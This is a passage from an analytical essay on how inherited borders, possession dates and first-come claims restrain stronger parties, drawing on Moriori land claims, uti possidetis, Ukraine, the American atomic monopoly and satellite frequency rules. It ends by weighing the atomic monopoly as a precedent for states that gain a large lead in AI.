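The judges in effect applied Hume's rule of present possession, treating 1840 as the founding of a new society, so they recognised only conquests made before that year. Any other date would have favoured different claimants. A date of 1820, for instance, would have helped Moriori and the exiles from Taranaki but dispossessed people who had lived on conquered land for 40 years. Governments had to make a similar choice when empires later withdrew from their colonies.

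There is a good case for some fixed date, because if the court had recognised later conquests, tribes would have had a reason to keep fighting. Reopening old claims was also dangerous. In 1869 a Ngāti Maniapoto party killed several Europeans at a government redoubt near Poutama, and Boast cites evidence that the party meant to show it would not give up the area to the returning Ngāti Tama.

But the judges could have fixed the date without awarding nearly everything to the conquerors. Moriori were still living on their islands in 1840. They lost because the court held that conquest had ended their title, though under custom defeat did not always end title completely. For example, the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates breaches of the treaty, found in *Te Tau Ihu o te Waka a Maui* (2007) that eight tribes in the northern South Island all had valid customary rights in 1840. Three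 had lived there before the wars, and the other five had arrived during the migrations and conquests.

The tribunal had already criticised the Chathams decision in a report of 2001. According to the NZ Herald, it found that the court had used criteria that fell short of what the treaty required. It also thought that a Māori panel would have reached a different result. Boast doubts this, because a Māori assessor sat with Rogan and played an active part, and because Māori at the time may have held the same views about conquest as Ngāti Mutunga did. Boast accepts that the outcome was a great injustice to Moriori, but stresses that Ngāti Mutunga could hardly afford to give up the Chathams after losing Taranaki. (He had given evidence for Ngāti Mutunga in the tribunal's inquiry.)

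The historians Bryan Gilling and Michael King raise the more basic objection that the court judged the Moriori by Māori custom instead of their own. Moriori had renounced killing centuries earlier and kept to this when the invaders came. In a statement Scoop published before the Moriori signed a settlement with the Crown in 2020, Solomon argued that under Moriori law they had therefore never been conquered. If one side believes that winning a war transfers land and the other does not, they share no rule about possession to fall back on. The court did not find a shared rule either, and enforced the conquerors' rule.

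This history shows that possession can fail badly as a restraint when one side gains a large lead in weapons. It doesn't show how large the lead must be, because histories of the wars record the attacks much more fully than the occasions when an armed tribe left its neighbours alone. Judges, rather than the tribes' own expectations, made 1840 the date that mattered. They chose it 26 years afterwards, and a government stronger than any single tribe enforced it. The choice has nevertheless lasted. *Maori Kamo v Conservation* (2020) describes a Court of Appeal case over a historic reserve in the Chathams in which Ngāti Mutunga still relied on the ruling of 1870.

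## Inherited borders after empires fall

When an empire withdraws, the governments that replace it must decide which date's holdings should count, as New Zealand's judges did with their 1840 rule. They usually follow *uti possidetis*, a legal rule under which new states keep the administrative boundaries they inherit. Boundaries between districts of the same empire become international frontiers at independence. Most of these boundaries are still in place, although the new neighbours were often very unequal and few of them had any say in where the lines ran.

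### Two meanings of uti possidetis

The phrase "uti possidetis" comes from an order in Roman law that meant "as you possess, so may you possess". When two people disputed a piece of land, a magistrate forbade the challenger to oust the current holder by force, unless the holder had taken the land from the challenger by force or stealth, or was there with the challenger's permission. The challenger could still sue, but he had to prove that he owned the land. European diplomats later borrowed the phrase for peace treaties. Territory that a treaty did not mention went to whichever side's army held it when the fighting stopped.

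The Spanish American republics gave the phrase a different meaning in the early nineteenth century. Each republic would keep the territory of the Spanish province it had replaced, as Spanish law defined it in 1810 for most of South America and in 1821 for Central America. Lawyers call this *uti possidetis juris* because it depends on legal title rather than on where anyone's soldiers or settlers are. Huge areas that no Spanish official had ever controlled therefore belonged to some republic. When the Swiss government arbitrated between Colombia and Venezuela in 1922, it pointed out that this left no unowned land in the former Spanish colonies for a European power to claim by getting there first.

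Brazil, a former Portuguese colony, preferred to base borders on actual possession, because its settlers had moved far west of the old colonial limits. It signed border treaties on this basis with Peru in 1851 and Bolivia in 1867. Both sides in these negotiations could appeal to *uti possidetis*, and the version they chose decided who got the land.

The rule did not keep Spanish America at peace. Spanish decrees contradicted one another and few people had surveyed the interior, so two states could accept the rule and still disagree about where the border was. Bolivia and Paraguay both had colonial documents to support their claims to the Chaco, a dry lowland between them, and perhaps 100,000 people died when they fought over it from 1932 to 1935. Ecuador and Peru fought over their border three times in the twentieth century and settled it only in 1998. Chile's war with Bolivia and Peru, which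 began in 1879, is stronger evidence against the rule, because Chile won and kept Bolivia's whole coast, including land well beyond anything the two countries had seriously disputed.

### Africa's choice in 1964

By 1964 more than 30 African countries were independent, and most of their borders separated people who spoke the same language or belonged to the same kingdom. Morocco and Algeria had already fought over their shared border in 1963. At a summit in Cairo in July 1964, the members of the new Organization of African Unity pledged to respect the borders they had at independence. Morocco and Somalia, which both wanted land across an inherited border, did not accept the resolution.

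Burkina Faso and Mali later asked the International Court of Justice to find such a line. France had ruled both countries, so their border had been an internal one. France had also abolished Upper Volta, as Burkina Faso was then called, in 1932, divided it among the neighbouring colonies and recreated it in 1947. The two states agreed to keep the colonial border but disagreed about where it ran. They fought over it in 1974 and again in December 1985, while the case was before the court.

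Five of the court's judges decided the case in December 1986. They held that *uti possidetis* applies wherever a colony becomes independent, and not just in Spanish America. Its purpose, in their view, is to stop new states from fighting over their frontiers once the colonial power has gone. They compared the rule to a photograph of the territory at the moment of independence. They also explained how to weigh legal title against actual administration:

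- If a state has legal title but another state has been running the area, title wins.
- If the documents are unclear, the way officials behaved on the ground helps to interpret them.
- If nobody has a document, that behaviour can decide the matter.

None of this settled the border at a pool called Soum, so the judges divided the pool in two on grounds of fairness. Overall, each state received roughly half of the disputed area, and both accepted the result.

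The judges admitted that the rule seems to conflict with the right of peoples to choose their own government. They still thought African states had been wise to keep the territorial status quo, because independence had been hard to win and a general redrawing of borders could have endangered it.

### Why unequal states accepted the lines

One reason African states kept their inherited borders is that most had several neighbours, some stronger and some weaker than themselves. Suppose a state has five neighbours. It would gain 4 by reopening its border with a weaker neighbour and lose 4 by reopening its border with a stronger one, and it would lose another 2 in soldiers and trade in each dispute. If it reopened all five borders, a state stronger than three of its neighbours would gain 12, lose 8 to the other two and lose 10 in the disputes, leaving it 6 worse off than if it had left the borders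 alone. A state stronger than all five would gain 20 and lose 10 in the disputes, leaving it 10 better off.

This argument therefore works for states of middling strength but not for the strongest. It also assumes that reopening one border reopens all of them. A strong state would like to reopen only the border it cares about, but it holds back because it fears that others will treat this as a precedent.

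Jeffrey Herbst suggested another reason in *States and Power in Africa* (2000). Many new governments could barely control the countryside they already had, so gaining more of it was worth little to them. The capital, police force and tax system they had inherited worked, if at all, within the colonial borders. Nigeria was far more powerful than Benin, but its leaders worried much more about holding Nigeria together than about expanding, especially after the region of Biafra tried to secede in 1967.

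Outsiders also made conquest less attractive. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and foreign policy, imperial powers had often protected their territories' boundaries against neighbours, and by the time they left, other governments had begun to support the inherited borders to prevent wars. In 1977, for example, Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia inhabited mainly by Somalis. Ethiopia was in turmoil after a revolution, which gave Somalia a brief military advantage, and the Somali army took most of the region within months. The Soviet Union then sent Ethiopia large quantities of arms, Cuba sent thousands of soldiers, and by March 1978 Somalia had lost everything it had taken.

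The best African example of a strong state giving way to an inherited border is Nigeria's dispute with Cameroon over the Bakassi peninsula, which lies close to offshore oil and whose inhabitants were mostly Nigerian. In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded the peninsula to Cameroon, relying on a 1913 agreement between Britain and Germany. Nigeria had about eight times Cameroon's population and had soldiers on the peninsula. It rejected the judgment at first, but withdrew its troops in 2006 and completed the handover in 2008. The inherited border prevailed over both strength and possession, but it took a court ruling, a United Nations mediator and pressure from Western governments.

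Fixed borders may also have done serious harm. War on the Rocks argues that rulers who do not fear invasion have less reason to build a state that can govern its whole territory. The political scientist Boaz Atzili makes a similar argument and adds that weak states breed civil wars that spill over into their neighbours. If so, *uti possidetis* may have replaced some of the violence between states with violence inside them.

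### Yugoslavia's internal boundaries

When Yugoslavia broke up in 1991, the only borders between its republics were internal ones drawn by its communist government rather than by a colonial ruler. Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia did not want to become minorities in new states, and by the end of 1991 Serb forces and the Yugoslav army held more than a quarter of Croatia.

The European Community had set up a commission of five constitutional judges, led by the French lawyer Robert Badinter, to advise on the break-up of Yugoslavia. Serbia asked whether the lines between the republics counted as frontiers in international law. In Opinion No. 3, of January 1992, the commission answered that they did, and that they could be changed by free agreement but not by force. It relied on the Burkina Faso/Mali judgment, but critics objected that the judges in that case had been discussing decolonisation. A line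 between two provinces does little harm while people can cross it freely, and the officials who draw it have no reason to ask whether it would make a good frontier.

The opinion did not stop the fighting. About 100,000 people died in Bosnia between 1992 and 1995, and for most of that time Serb forces held around 70 per cent of the country. But the borders of the former republics survived the war. Croatia took back most of its lost territory by force in 1995 and recovered the rest by agreement in 1998, which restored the boundary it had as a Yugoslav republic. Bosnia also kept its outer border. The peace agreement of 1995 divided the land within it, giving 51 per cent to a federation of Bosniaks and Croats and 49 per cent to a Serb republic. Mediators had proposed these shares a year earlier, but the Serbs accepted them only after military defeats had cut their holdings to about half.

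Changes in power therefore affected the outer border and the internal division very differently. The outer border had a clear location and foreign recognition, and it was restored even after armies had overrun it. Inside Bosnia there was no accepted line, and the settlement came close to both an equal split and the positions of the armies.

It can also be unclear which internal boundary a new state inherits. Kosovo was a province of Serbia, not a republic, so the commission's reasoning did not cover it. When Kosovo declared independence in 2008, it used the old provincial line, which Serbia still treats as internal.

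### Old lines as a cause of peace and of disputes

These cases are famous partly because something went wrong in them, so they are a poor guide to how inherited borders usually fare. In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, Carter and Goemans (2011) studied the new international borders that resulted from secession, partition and the use of force in the twentieth century. They found that states mostly drew these borders along earlier administrative frontiers, rather than around national groups or along defensible ground. They also found that borders that followed administrative frontiers later gave rise to fewer territorial disputes, and that those disputes were much less likely to lead to a military confrontation.

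Carter and Goemans's explanation is close to Schelling's. In the short term, two governments have to agree quickly on one line out of many, and an existing line is easy to find. In the long term, traders, police and tax collectors on both sides need to know where one jurisdiction ends, and they already know if the line has been there for decades. Carter and Goemans later found that borders along old administrative lines also become stable much faster than other new borders. This speed matters a great deal if power is shifting, because a border that needs 30 years to settle may be challenged before then.

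Some of the difference in later conflict could come from how the border changed hands rather than where it runs. States may choose the old line when they are already on fairly good terms. A victor that imposes a completely new line leaves a resentful loser, who would probably have been resentful wherever the line ran.

Old borders can also start disputes. In *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* (2016), Scott Abramson and David Carter mapped Europe's boundaries from before the French Revolution and compared them with later territorial claims. They found that states were more likely to claim land where an earlier boundary had run. An old boundary gives a government a specific line to claim up to and an argument that people at home and abroad will recognise, even if the boundary lost its legal force a century ago.

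The number of old lines may explain both findings. Most African colonies had a single, unmistakable boundary with each neighbour at independence. A European province might have belonged to four states in 300 years, each of which left its own line. Schelling's couple, separated in a department store, would face the same problem if the store had three lost-and-found desks. Each old line is conspicuous to the side that would gain from it, and *uti possidetis* helps by setting a date that determines which line to use.

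European governments also seem to have waited for a good moment to revive old claims. Abramson and Carter, in *Systemic Instability and the Emergence of Border Disputes*, show that most territorial claims in Europe date from times when the region's great powers were in crisis, as in 1848 and 1870. They argue that states that want to change a border have more reason to try when the powers that manage the system are busy elsewhere. If a third state that would have defended a border between two small states becomes weaker, the border can thus become less secure even though neither small state has grown stronger.

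### States that want only a little more

Borders may last for a simpler reason than focal points. Schultz and Goemans (2019), in *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war*, begin by observing that states rarely bargain over all the territory they could fight for, and instead argue over a particular valley, island or province. This is puzzling in the standard bargaining model, where a side that becomes stronger should ask for more.

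Schultz and Goemans think that most states have limited aims. Extra land may bring little benefit, and its people may be expensive to absorb and control. If A holds 30 per cent of the valley, wants all of it and faces a war cost of 0.1, it gains by attacking once its chance of winning passes 0.4. Now suppose that A wants only one more district, worth a tenth of the valley's value, because ruling the land beyond would cost as much as it yields. Winning the whole valley then gives A land worth 0.4 to it, and losing leaves it with nothing. Fighting is worth 0.4*p* − 0.1, so even if A is certain to win, it gets no more than the 0.3 it already has.

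A can still credibly threaten a small war over the district. If that war would do only 0.02 of damage to A, A gains by fighting whenever its chance of winning is above 0.2. It will claim the same district whether that chance is 0.3 or 0.9, and once it has the district, it has no reason to ask for more.

In standard models, a state that demands little makes its threat of war less believable, since few states would fight a costly war for a small gain. The target may also suspect that more demands will follow, as in Ethelred's trap. Schultz and Goemans show with a formal model that a small demand can be credible if some states really have limited aims. The target is then more willing to meet the demand, and the resulting border can withstand later shocks to relative power.

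In territorial conflicts from 1947 to 2000, the area in dispute was only weakly related to the relative power of the two states, and dramatic changes in power did not affect it. States that claimed less were more likely to win some concession.

The stronger side's limited aims are a serious alternative to the focal-point explanation, because both predict that a border will stay put while power changes. If the focal point is what restrains the stronger side, that side wants more land but holds back because it cannot find another line at which both sides would expect it to stop. If its aims are limited, it would stay where it is even if nobody knew of the old line. The two explanations are easiest to tell apart when the line loses its authority, for instance because a third state violates a similar one and goes unpunished. A state restrained by the focal point might then advance, while one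 with limited aims would not.

Many claims end at an old boundary. A government may stop there because it wants no more or because it has no argument for more, and the data on claims cannot fully separate these explanations. A small area is also easier to concede, whatever the other side believes about the claimant's intentions. A better test would look at places where an old line runs through land that is much the same on both sides, so that a state that wanted the near side for its people or resources would also want the far side. If claims still stopped at the line, limited aims could hardly explain it.

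Limited aims also offer less security than they seem to, because they depend on what the stronger side wants and how hard it is to rule other people, and either can change. A new leader may want more than the last one did, and better surveillance or a more compliant population makes conquered land easier to hold. After such a change, a large advantage in power that had been harmless for decades becomes dangerous.

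### Whether conquest has declined

Mark Zacher argued in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) that states had come to regard the use of force to change borders as illegitimate. By his count, about 80 per cent of territorial wars between 1648 and 1945 ended with a transfer of territory, compared with about 30 per cent of those between 1946 and 2000. He thought the norm emerged after the First World War, that most states accepted it between 1945 and the mid-1970s, and that they had since built it into treaties and organisations.

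Unlike a focal point, a norm of this kind raises a violator's cost of fighting, because other states punish violations. If sanctions and lost allies added 0.15 to A's cost of war in the valley, A's limit would rise from 0.4 to 0.55. States still have to know which border the norm protects, and it is usually the one set by *uti possidetis*.

Dan Altman challenged Zacher's account in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020). Using more complete data, he found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but attempts to seize parts of them had remained far more common than earlier researchers thought. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and tried to occupy a large area. Since then, it has more often seized a small area and hoped that the other side would not fight for it. Challengers increasingly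 chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. In an earlier study, Altman had counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, compared with 13 cases in which a state gave up territory in response to a public threat.

Altman's results count against the idea that a clear line is safe because the other side will resist any crossing, however small. Defenders often let small crossings go. But the victims sometimes fought back, and Altman found that these seizures remained a leading cause of war. Zacher and Altman can both be right if the norm mainly brings punishment for large wars of conquest. A state that wants land then has a reason to take it in pieces too small to trigger that punishment. The rising side in Fearon's slicing model does much the same, except that here the state takes the land first and leaves the other side to decide whether to fight.

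### Ukraine's two status quos

Ukraine became independent in 1991 with the boundaries it had as a Soviet republic. They included Crimea, which the Soviet government had transferred from Russia to Ukraine in 1954. Russia accepted these boundaries in a declaration by the former Soviet republics in December 1991. In 1994 it again promised to respect them, when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and in 2003 it signed a treaty describing the land border. The inherited line held for 23 years, although Russia was much stronger than Ukraine throughout.

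In 2014, after Ukraine's president fled the country during mass protests, Russia seized Crimea with very little fighting and then backed an armed revolt in the east. In February 2022 it invaded the rest of the country. Three days before the invasion, Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, reminded the UN Security Council that African states had also inherited borders they had not drawn. He said they had kept those borders because otherwise they would still be fighting bloody wars decades later. In October 2022, the General Assembly voted 143 to 5 to condemn Russia's annexation of four more Ukrainian regions.

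The war is hard to explain by a sudden rise in Russia's strength. Russia had modernised its army since 2008, but the larger change seems to have been in what its leaders wanted and what losses they expected from a war. In 2021 President Vladimir Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and Russia's initial advance on Kyiv suggests that he expected a short war. The attack may also have been partly preventive, since Ukraine was building closer military ties with the West. On any of these readings, the 1991 border protected Ukraine only as long as Russia's aims stayed limited or its leaders expected heavy losses from a war.

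Since 2022 two lines in Ukraine have had some claim to be the status quo. One is the 1991 border, which nearly every government recognises as the legal one. The other is the line of contact between the armies, which marks the territory each side actually controls and by the end of 2025 left Russia with about a fifth of the country. The two lines correspond, in that order, to two old meanings of *uti possidetis*: the borders a new state inherits, and the territory each army holds when the fighting stops.

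Negotiators have increasingly started from the line of contact. In October 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky and several European leaders issued a joint statement calling it the starting point for negotiations, while insisting that nobody should change international borders by force. They were in effect proposing one line for the ceasefire and another for legal title. In June 2024 Putin had demanded more land than Russia held, insisting that Ukraine withdraw from the whole of the four regions, up to their administrative boundaries. So even a government that had rejected the inherited border used inherited lines to define its demands.

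A 28-point plan that American officials circulated in November 2025 used different lines in different regions. Russia would have got Crimea, Luhansk and all of Donetsk, including the part its army had failed to take. Kherson and Zaporizhzhia would have been divided along the line of contact, and elsewhere Russia would have withdrawn to the 1991 border. Ukraine objected most strongly to giving up the land it still held in Donetsk, and this remained the main territorial obstacle when Ukrainian, Russian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi in January 2026.

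The line of contact appeals to mediators because neither army has to retreat. It reflects the balance of power better than the 1991 border does, but it moves whenever one side advances, so a side that expects to advance has a reason to delay a ceasefire. In the Korean War, the communist side first asked to return to the 38th parallel, the prewar boundary, but the two sides agreed in November 1951 to use the line of contact instead. They fought for another 20 months, mostly over prisoners of war. The line has hardly moved since the 1953 armistice, though neither Korean government gave up its claim to the other half of the country. The positions of armies had also largely determined the division of Europe after 1945, at a time when only one of the two leading powers had the atomic bomb.

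## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In between, only the United States had the bomb, yet the line between the two powers' armies in Europe hardly moved. This seems to be good evidence that an existing division can survive a large shift in power, though its strength depends on how much the bomb changed each side's chance of winning a war.

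### The division of Europe in 1945

American, British and Soviet officials drew Germany's occupation zones in 1944, before their armies had entered the country in strength. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, American troops were well inside the future Soviet zone. Churchill wanted to keep them there as leverage, but President Harry Truman pulled them back in early July. The Soviets then let Western troops into their agreed sectors of Berlin, which lay inside the Soviet zone. The Allies thus divided Germany along the line they had agreed in advance rather than where their armies had stopped, about two weeks before anyone knew that the bomb would work.

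Further east, the armies mattered more. Baliga and Sjöström note that the Allies had agreed at Yalta in February 1945 to free elections in Eastern Europe, but the Soviet Union then violated the agreement by occupying the region. Following Schelling, they explain the peace by mutual concession. The West did not fight for Hungary or Czechoslovakia, and the Soviets did not fight for Western Europe, because neither side could have withdrawn its troops without greatly damaging its reputation.

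Stalin was also cautious outside Europe, according to the book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. In August 1945 he asked Truman for an occupation zone in Japan. Truman refused, and within two weeks the Soviet military had forbidden its ships and planes even to head towards Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed deadline of March 1946 but were gone by May. Later that year Stalin pressed Turkey for control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, then dropped the demand.

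### The bombs and the means of delivering them

The United States had very few atomic bombs before 1948, according to both the official stockpile figures from the US Department of Energy (DOE) and the higher figures in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs (DOE) | Bombs (Gartner) | Total yield in megatons (DOE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
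| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

Delivering atomic bombs was also difficult. From 1946 until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry one, and they had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 all the teams together could assemble two per day, so 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. Late that year General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, which was responsible for atomic attacks, and ordered a simulated raid. Half of the 303 bombing runs missed by more than three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy its target.

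The Soviet Union was far stronger on the ground. *Sword and Shield* says that Stalin cut his army from 12 million in 1945 to a little over 3 million in 1947, but that was still about twice the American total. In March 1949 the British estimated that Western forces could muster about ten divisions against a Soviet attack. The Soviets had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and at least 135 more at home. American intelligence thought the Soviets could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months.

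American war plans therefore called for Allied troops to retreat to Britain and the Suez area while bombers attacked Soviet industry. The United States would then raise an army to retake Europe. The Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might make the Soviet people more willing to fight (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

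### Calls for preventive war and their rejection

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs. In an April 1948 memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that destroying an enemy's bombers before they could take off was a form of defence. Others preferred an ultimatum. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

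A more official proposal came from the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, chaired by Karl Compton, the president of MIT. In December 1947 it recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that Truman should consider this. They marked the relevant paragraphs for him and acknowledged that the decision was political.

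Truman never adopted the proposal. In his memoirs he wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." When Anderson publicly recommended a preventive war in 1950, the head of the Air Force relieved him of his post. Gentile describes the idea as widespread, but he also quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who remembered its supporters as "a very small but earnest minority".

The fullest official reasoning is in NSC-68, a policy paper that Paul Nitze's team at the State Department completed in April 1950. It considered a deliberate war and rejected it for two kinds of reason:

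- An atomic attack would hurt the Soviet Union badly but would probably not make it surrender. Soviet forces could still occupy most of Eurasia, and Western Europe might not recover from the long war that followed.
- Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and even more people in Western Europe would doubt that the war was just. It would then be hard to build a stable international order, even after a victory.

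NSC 68 rejected preventive war, allowing a first strike only as a counter-attack against a blow already on its way. It also said that the United States was "not prepared to threaten" the use of its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into agreements, which ruled out the ultimatum Bertrand Russell had proposed.

NSC-68 is indirect evidence for the monopoly years, because the Soviets already had the bomb when it was written. Secretary of State Dean Acheson also said that it was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind" of the government into action. Stressing how little atomic bombs could do alone would have strengthened its case for a large military build-up. But the United States had about 300 bombs in 1950, and if those seemed too few to win quickly, the 13 it had in 1947 can hardly have seemed enough.

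### The Berlin blockade

The Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, made the main attempt to change the division during the monopoly. In early 1948 the United States, Britain and France began to turn their zones of Germany into a West German state. Soviet leaders feared that the richer part of Germany would join a hostile bloc. They first held up trains to Berlin, and in June, after the Western powers announced a new currency, they cut the city's road, rail and river links with the Western zones. They hoped to force the Western powers to negotiate over Germany's future or abandon Berlin.

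The United States and Britain supplied West Berlin by air for almost a year, and both sides refrained from some obvious moves. The Soviets did not shoot down the transport planes or jam the radars that guided them, and Soviet officials kept working with Western ones at the centre that managed the air routes. The Soviets also let food and coal reach the Western sectors from the Soviet zone. The American military governor, General Lucius Clay, proposed sending an armed convoy up the road, but the United States did not send one. It did send 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, but the planes could not carry atomic bombs, and American officials made little effort to use them as a threat.

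In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade, having failed to stop the creation of West Germany. The Soviets soon acknowledged an obligation to keep the land routes open.

Schelling's idea of a focal point fits the Berlin blockade well. The four powers had agreed on the air corridors in writing in 1945, but the Western right to use the roads and railways rested on much vaguer understandings. The Soviets blocked the ground routes, where Western rights were unclear, but did not block the air corridors. Berlin was also a natural place to stop, since taking it would not have put Soviet troops in any of the Western zones.

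The Soviets may have respected the air corridors simply because they had no safe way to close them, regardless of any agreement. They could block a road and leave the other side to fire first, but stopping a plane usually meant shooting at it. However, the Soviets also didn't jam the radars, which would have hindered the airlift without a shot. This is some evidence for the focal point explanation, although jamming could also have caused fatal crashes.

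The bomb's role is uncertain. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* presents good evidence that Soviet leaders feared it in general. Stalin told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would remove "the great danger from us", and in 1950 he worried that even a few bombs could destroy Moscow. But there is little direct evidence that he considered an American atomic response when making decisions about Berlin. The historian David Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak.

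### Why the United States did not use its advantage

The occupation lines would explain American restraint only if American leaders wanted land beyond them and could have taken it with acceptable losses and risks. Korea suggests that a line alone would not have stopped them. In October 1950 American-led forces crossed the 38th parallel because they expected to unify the country fairly easily. North Korea had already weakened the parallel's authority by crossing it first, but the Soviets had likewise broken their promises about Eastern Europe.

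The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1946 and 1947, but it explains later years less well. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs, far more than the Soviet Union, and it still did not attack. Soviet conventional strength is a better explanation for the whole period. Throughout those years, the Red Army could have responded to an American attack by occupying America's allies in Western Europe.

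*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a document in the US Defense Department's files, names moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason the United States did not start one. This aversion was real but limited. Truman objected to starting a war, but much less to killing people in cities once one had begun. In September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons in a war, and he told his defence secretary that he would order their use if he had to.

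Poor intelligence probably also reduced the pressure to act. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, such forecasts were a crucial driver of policy. In the two-period model of preventive war, the side that expects to decline has a reason to attack, but officials who expected the monopoly to last another four years could wait while their stockpile grew. The Soviet test removed that reason for delay. If that reason had been the main restraint, support for an attack should have prevailed in late 1949 or 1950, when the United States was still far ahead. Calls for preventive war did become more public, but the administration rejected them.

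Records of what officials said about ultimatums would help distinguish the remaining explanations. Few people would have died if an ultimatum had succeeded, so an official held back mainly by horror at a surprise attack might have supported issuing one. An official who feared for Western Europe would have opposed it unless he was confident that Stalin would give in. If the lines themselves mattered, we would expect officials who considered moving them to worry about where the two sides would stop next. It would also help to know what Truman's advisers said when they assumed that an attack would succeed quickly. Most surviving arguments, like those in NSC-68, combine moral and military objections, so we can't tell whether either would have been enough alone.

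### How much the bomb changed the odds

The monopoly is evidence that possession kept the peace only if the United States could have gained by fighting and still respected the existing division. It probably could not have gained. The bomb would have made the opening months of a war far more destructive for the Soviet Union, but it would not have stopped the Red Army from reaching the Channel. In a long war, the United States had a good chance of winning even without the bomb, because its economy was around three times as large as the Soviet Union's. The bomb may therefore have raised *p*, the probability of an American victory, only modestly.

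A war would also have been enormously destructive, and the United States and its allies already held most of what they wanted. American officials considered Western Europe, Japan and the Middle East the critical regions, and the Soviet Union controlled none of them.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Western side held 0.6 of the total value at stake and the bomb raised its chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.8. If its losses from war had been only 0.1, it would have gained by attacking once its chance of winning passed 0.7, and its restraint would need a special explanation. If losing Western Europe for several years had raised those losses to 0.3, the threshold would have been 0.9. With losses of 0.4 or more, it would not have gained by attacking even if victory were certain. So with losses of 0.3 or more, the old division would have survived the rise from 0.6 to 0.8 whether or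 not anyone regarded it as a focal point.

### The monopoly as a precedent for AI

The United States spent most of its four-year atomic monopoly with too few bombs and bombers to defeat the Soviet Union quickly. This history gives little support to the view, held by some writers on AI, that 1945–49 was a missed chance for domination. Dialogue Review claims that the United States could have used its monopoly to become an unchallengeable world government. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on an AI forum, suggests that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to get one's way on everything indefinitely. Both claims would be more plausible if the American lead had begun with hundreds of deliverable bombs. A comment on the post adds that Americans would not have accepted killing millions of people in a war they couldn't see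 as self-defence, so whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on what its holder is willing to do.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that states will threaten to sabotage any country that nears dominance in AI, and compares the result to the mutual deterrence that followed the American nuclear monopoly. But the Soviet Union, which knew of the American project during the war, responded with spying and a crash programme of its own, and neither country attacked the other's project. The precedent therefore supports predicting a race much more than predicting sabotage, although the Soviets had few ways to reach American laboratories, and cyberattacks may make AI projects easier to disrupt.

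Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts the analogy between the bomb and AI for two reasons. A breakthrough in AI might leave no trace comparable to the radioactive particles that aircraft collected after the Soviet test, and some American officials refused to believe even that evidence. The article also contrasts the bomb's instant effect with the years that a general-purpose technology takes to spread. The first point seems right, and it matters because rivals who disagree about *p* are more likely to fight. The second overstates the contrast, because although Hiroshima changed how people thought about war almost overnight, the United States needed several years to build a force that could carry out its war plans.

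American restraint during the monopoly may offer only limited reassurance that a state with a large lead in AI would leave its rivals alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two problems with relying on past behaviour. A state's conduct while rivals can still constrain it may not predict what it does after a much larger shift in power, and its leaders and their aims can change. The first problem applies here, because the Red Army could have retaliated severely against any attack. A rival deciding whether to trust the leading state would learn more from cases in which that state could have taken something valuable with little harm to itself and chose not to.

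## First-come claims to orbits and radio frequencies

Most of the disputes so far concern things that somebody already held, but large parts of the space around the Earth are still unclaimed, as are many radio frequencies that satellites could use. The states and companies that want them differ widely in how fast they can launch. In November 2026 the US government gave the rocket company SpaceX permission to launch a million satellites, around 60 times as many as were then working in orbit.

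### How a state claims a frequency

Satellites that use the same frequency in the same part of the sky can drown out each other's signals. To prevent this, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps a list of who uses what, called the Master International Frequency Register. Companies can't apply to it themselves, so a government files on their behalf. For most large systems, the ITU describes three steps:

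1. Advance publication: the government describes the planned system, and the ITU publishes the description so that other governments can check whether it would affect them.
2. Coordination: the government negotiates with any others whose systems the new one might disturb.
3. Notification: the government asks the ITU to record the frequencies in the register.

The ITU calls this "first come, first served". Priority depends on the date on which the ITU receives a government's full details for coordination; the first step gives no priority, as the ITU explained in 1997. From that date, later applicants have to take the satellite system into account, even if nobody has built it yet. Suppose government A files its full details in March and government B files in June for the same frequencies. Both have to negotiate, but B must show that its satellites won't interfere with A's, perhaps by using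 less power or a different orbit. A's priority protects it from interference by latecomers but doesn't necessarily keep them out.

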